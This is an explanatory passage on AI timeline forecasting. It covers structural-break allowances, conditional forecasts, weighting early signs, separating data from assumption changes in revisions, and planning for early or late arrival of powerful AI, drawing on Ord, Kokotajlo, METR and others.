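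A forecast should include a separate allowance for structural breaks when the trend depends on spending decisions. In the earlier example with correlated shocks, one standard deviation of ten-year error was a factor of 5.9. Suppose there is also a one-in-three chance of a break halfway through the decade, which raises or lowers growth by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year with equal probability. Such a break changes the final value by a factor of about 32 in either direction, and one standard deviation rises to a factor of 14. Chip prices need a smaller allowance, because Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts already included breaks in the technologies they studied.

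Forecasting inputs separately from capability makes errors easier to find. If training compute in 2030 is close to the forecast but AI is much more capable than expected, the forecast was wrong about methods. The AI Futures model does this for revenue by tying it to capability, with a company's revenue growing about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead of extrapolating revenue over time. Slower data-centre growth can then push forecast revenue later, but the method leaves out other influences on revenue, such as how much compute a company reserves for customers.

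The time between AI being able to do a job and being used for it needs its own probability distribution. Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. A government forecasting employment needs to combine this distribution with the one for capability. Adding the two medians usually gives too early a date, because both distributions are skewed toward long delays.

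### Conditions, early signs and revisions

A forecaster can allow for a deliberate slowdown by estimating the chance of reaching the milestone without one and with one. If these chances are 60% and 20%, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Before August, some AI Futures forecasters had assumed there would be no slowdown, although their published notes implied that they had allowed for one.

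Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as predictions about cause and effect, a problem that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses. Governments are more likely to restrict AI after alarming progress. A forecast that assumes restrictions could therefore give an early date for a milestone, even if the restrictions delayed it. Someone deciding whether to restrict AI needs to compare the same world with and without the policy.

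According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Using them could make it much cheaper to revise a forecast often. But about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Success on ordinary questions also doesn't show that they can forecast twenty years ahead.

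A forecast is easier to check if it includes predictions that come due early. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but wishes the company had been more precise and had also predicted what would happen before then. Early predictions matter even more for Ord's forecast, because an event any time between 2029 and 2126 would fall inside his interval, so the final outcome alone would be weak evidence of how well he had forecast.

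Early signs are most useful when the forecaster decides in advance how much each should count. In the invented mixture, suppose the sign is that task time horizons keep doubling every four months or faster for the next 18 months. It has a 20% chance of appearing in the slowdown scenario, 50% if the trend continues, and 80% with acceleration, which gives a 44% chance across the mixture. If it appears, the scenarios' weights become 18%, 45% and 36%, and the ten-year forecast rises from 41% to 54%. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 31%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 41%, so the forecaster can't expect the check to raise or lower the forecast on average.

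Todd looked for signs of acceleration in benchmark scores, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing. That price should rise if better algorithms increase the value of each chip faster than manufacturers can supply new ones. Any one sign can mislead. Todd notes that the jump at Claude Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Infobae reports that METR later became confident that faster compute growth did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. This is better evidence that AI is speeding up research.

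Some signs of acceleration reach the public late or not at all. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration at the time. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

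Regular revisions help forecasters notice gradual changes as well as dramatic ones. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its dates every quarter, though METR's report on Anthropic prompted an extra update in November. A good revision also separates new data from changed assumptions. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues listed new METR results among their reasons for moving their dates earlier, but Kokotajlo had also lowered the task time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one. If the time horizon doubled steadily every four months, that change alone would bring the milestone about six months closer.

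News can also affect the near and far parts of a distribution differently. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 had brought no exceptionally fast progress. It treated the steady trend as some reason to raise the chance for 2033, but not a strong enough one.

The final statement can be short. Someone using the invented mixture might write: "As of November 2026, I give this milestone a 41% chance by 2036 and 62% by 2046, based on a 40% chance of a long slowdown." They should add the milestone's definition and say whether the numbers allow for deliberate restrictions. For a group forecast, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range that covers the middle half of individual answers. Otherwise readers can't tell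 whether everyone is uncertain or each person is confident of a different date.

### Planning for early and late arrival

An interval as wide as 3 to 100 years can still be useful, because many decisions need only a rough probability. Ord considers whether to write a book that would take about five years from planning to influencing people. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

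Suppose a slow project would achieve *k* times as much as a quick one, but nothing if AI transforms the world first. The slow project is better if the chance that it comes too late is below 1 − 1/*k*. If *k* is 3, the threshold is 67%. Someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% should then both choose the slow project, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

This comparison may leave out some advantages of quick work. Ord thinks work on AI safety and governance may be worth more now because few people do it. If that doubled the value of the quick project, the threshold would fall to 33%, and the two people would choose differently. A reader could also accept Ord's distribution and still concentrate on early arrival, because early arrival would leave less time to prepare and today's conditions are easier to plan for than later ones. Ord agrees that governments,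 academics and civil society should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone suggests. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field.

Planning only for the most likely period would be a mistake. Kokotajlo's March distribution gives a 28% chance of top-expert-level AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. On these numbers, a plan that works only if such AI arrives in the most likely term would have a 65% chance of failing. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly rejects any plan that needs AI to arrive after 2027, and any plan that fails if it doesn't arrive in 2027.

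In case powerful AI arrives late, Ord recommends making plans that depend less on present conditions. By 2035, different companies may lead AI, China may have a much stronger chip industry, and the public may support rules that seem impossible today. A government could therefore avoid writing rules around today's leading companies or the transformer. It could also start training people to evaluate AI systems now, which would help whenever powerful AI arrives.

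Wide forecasts are least useful when the exact year matters. A ministry can't use Ord's interval to choose the year for an expensive retraining programme, but it could design the programme now and agree on what would trigger it, such as a certain fall in employment in the most exposed jobs. Waiting for certainty is risky because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are already happening, when only crude responses would be possible.
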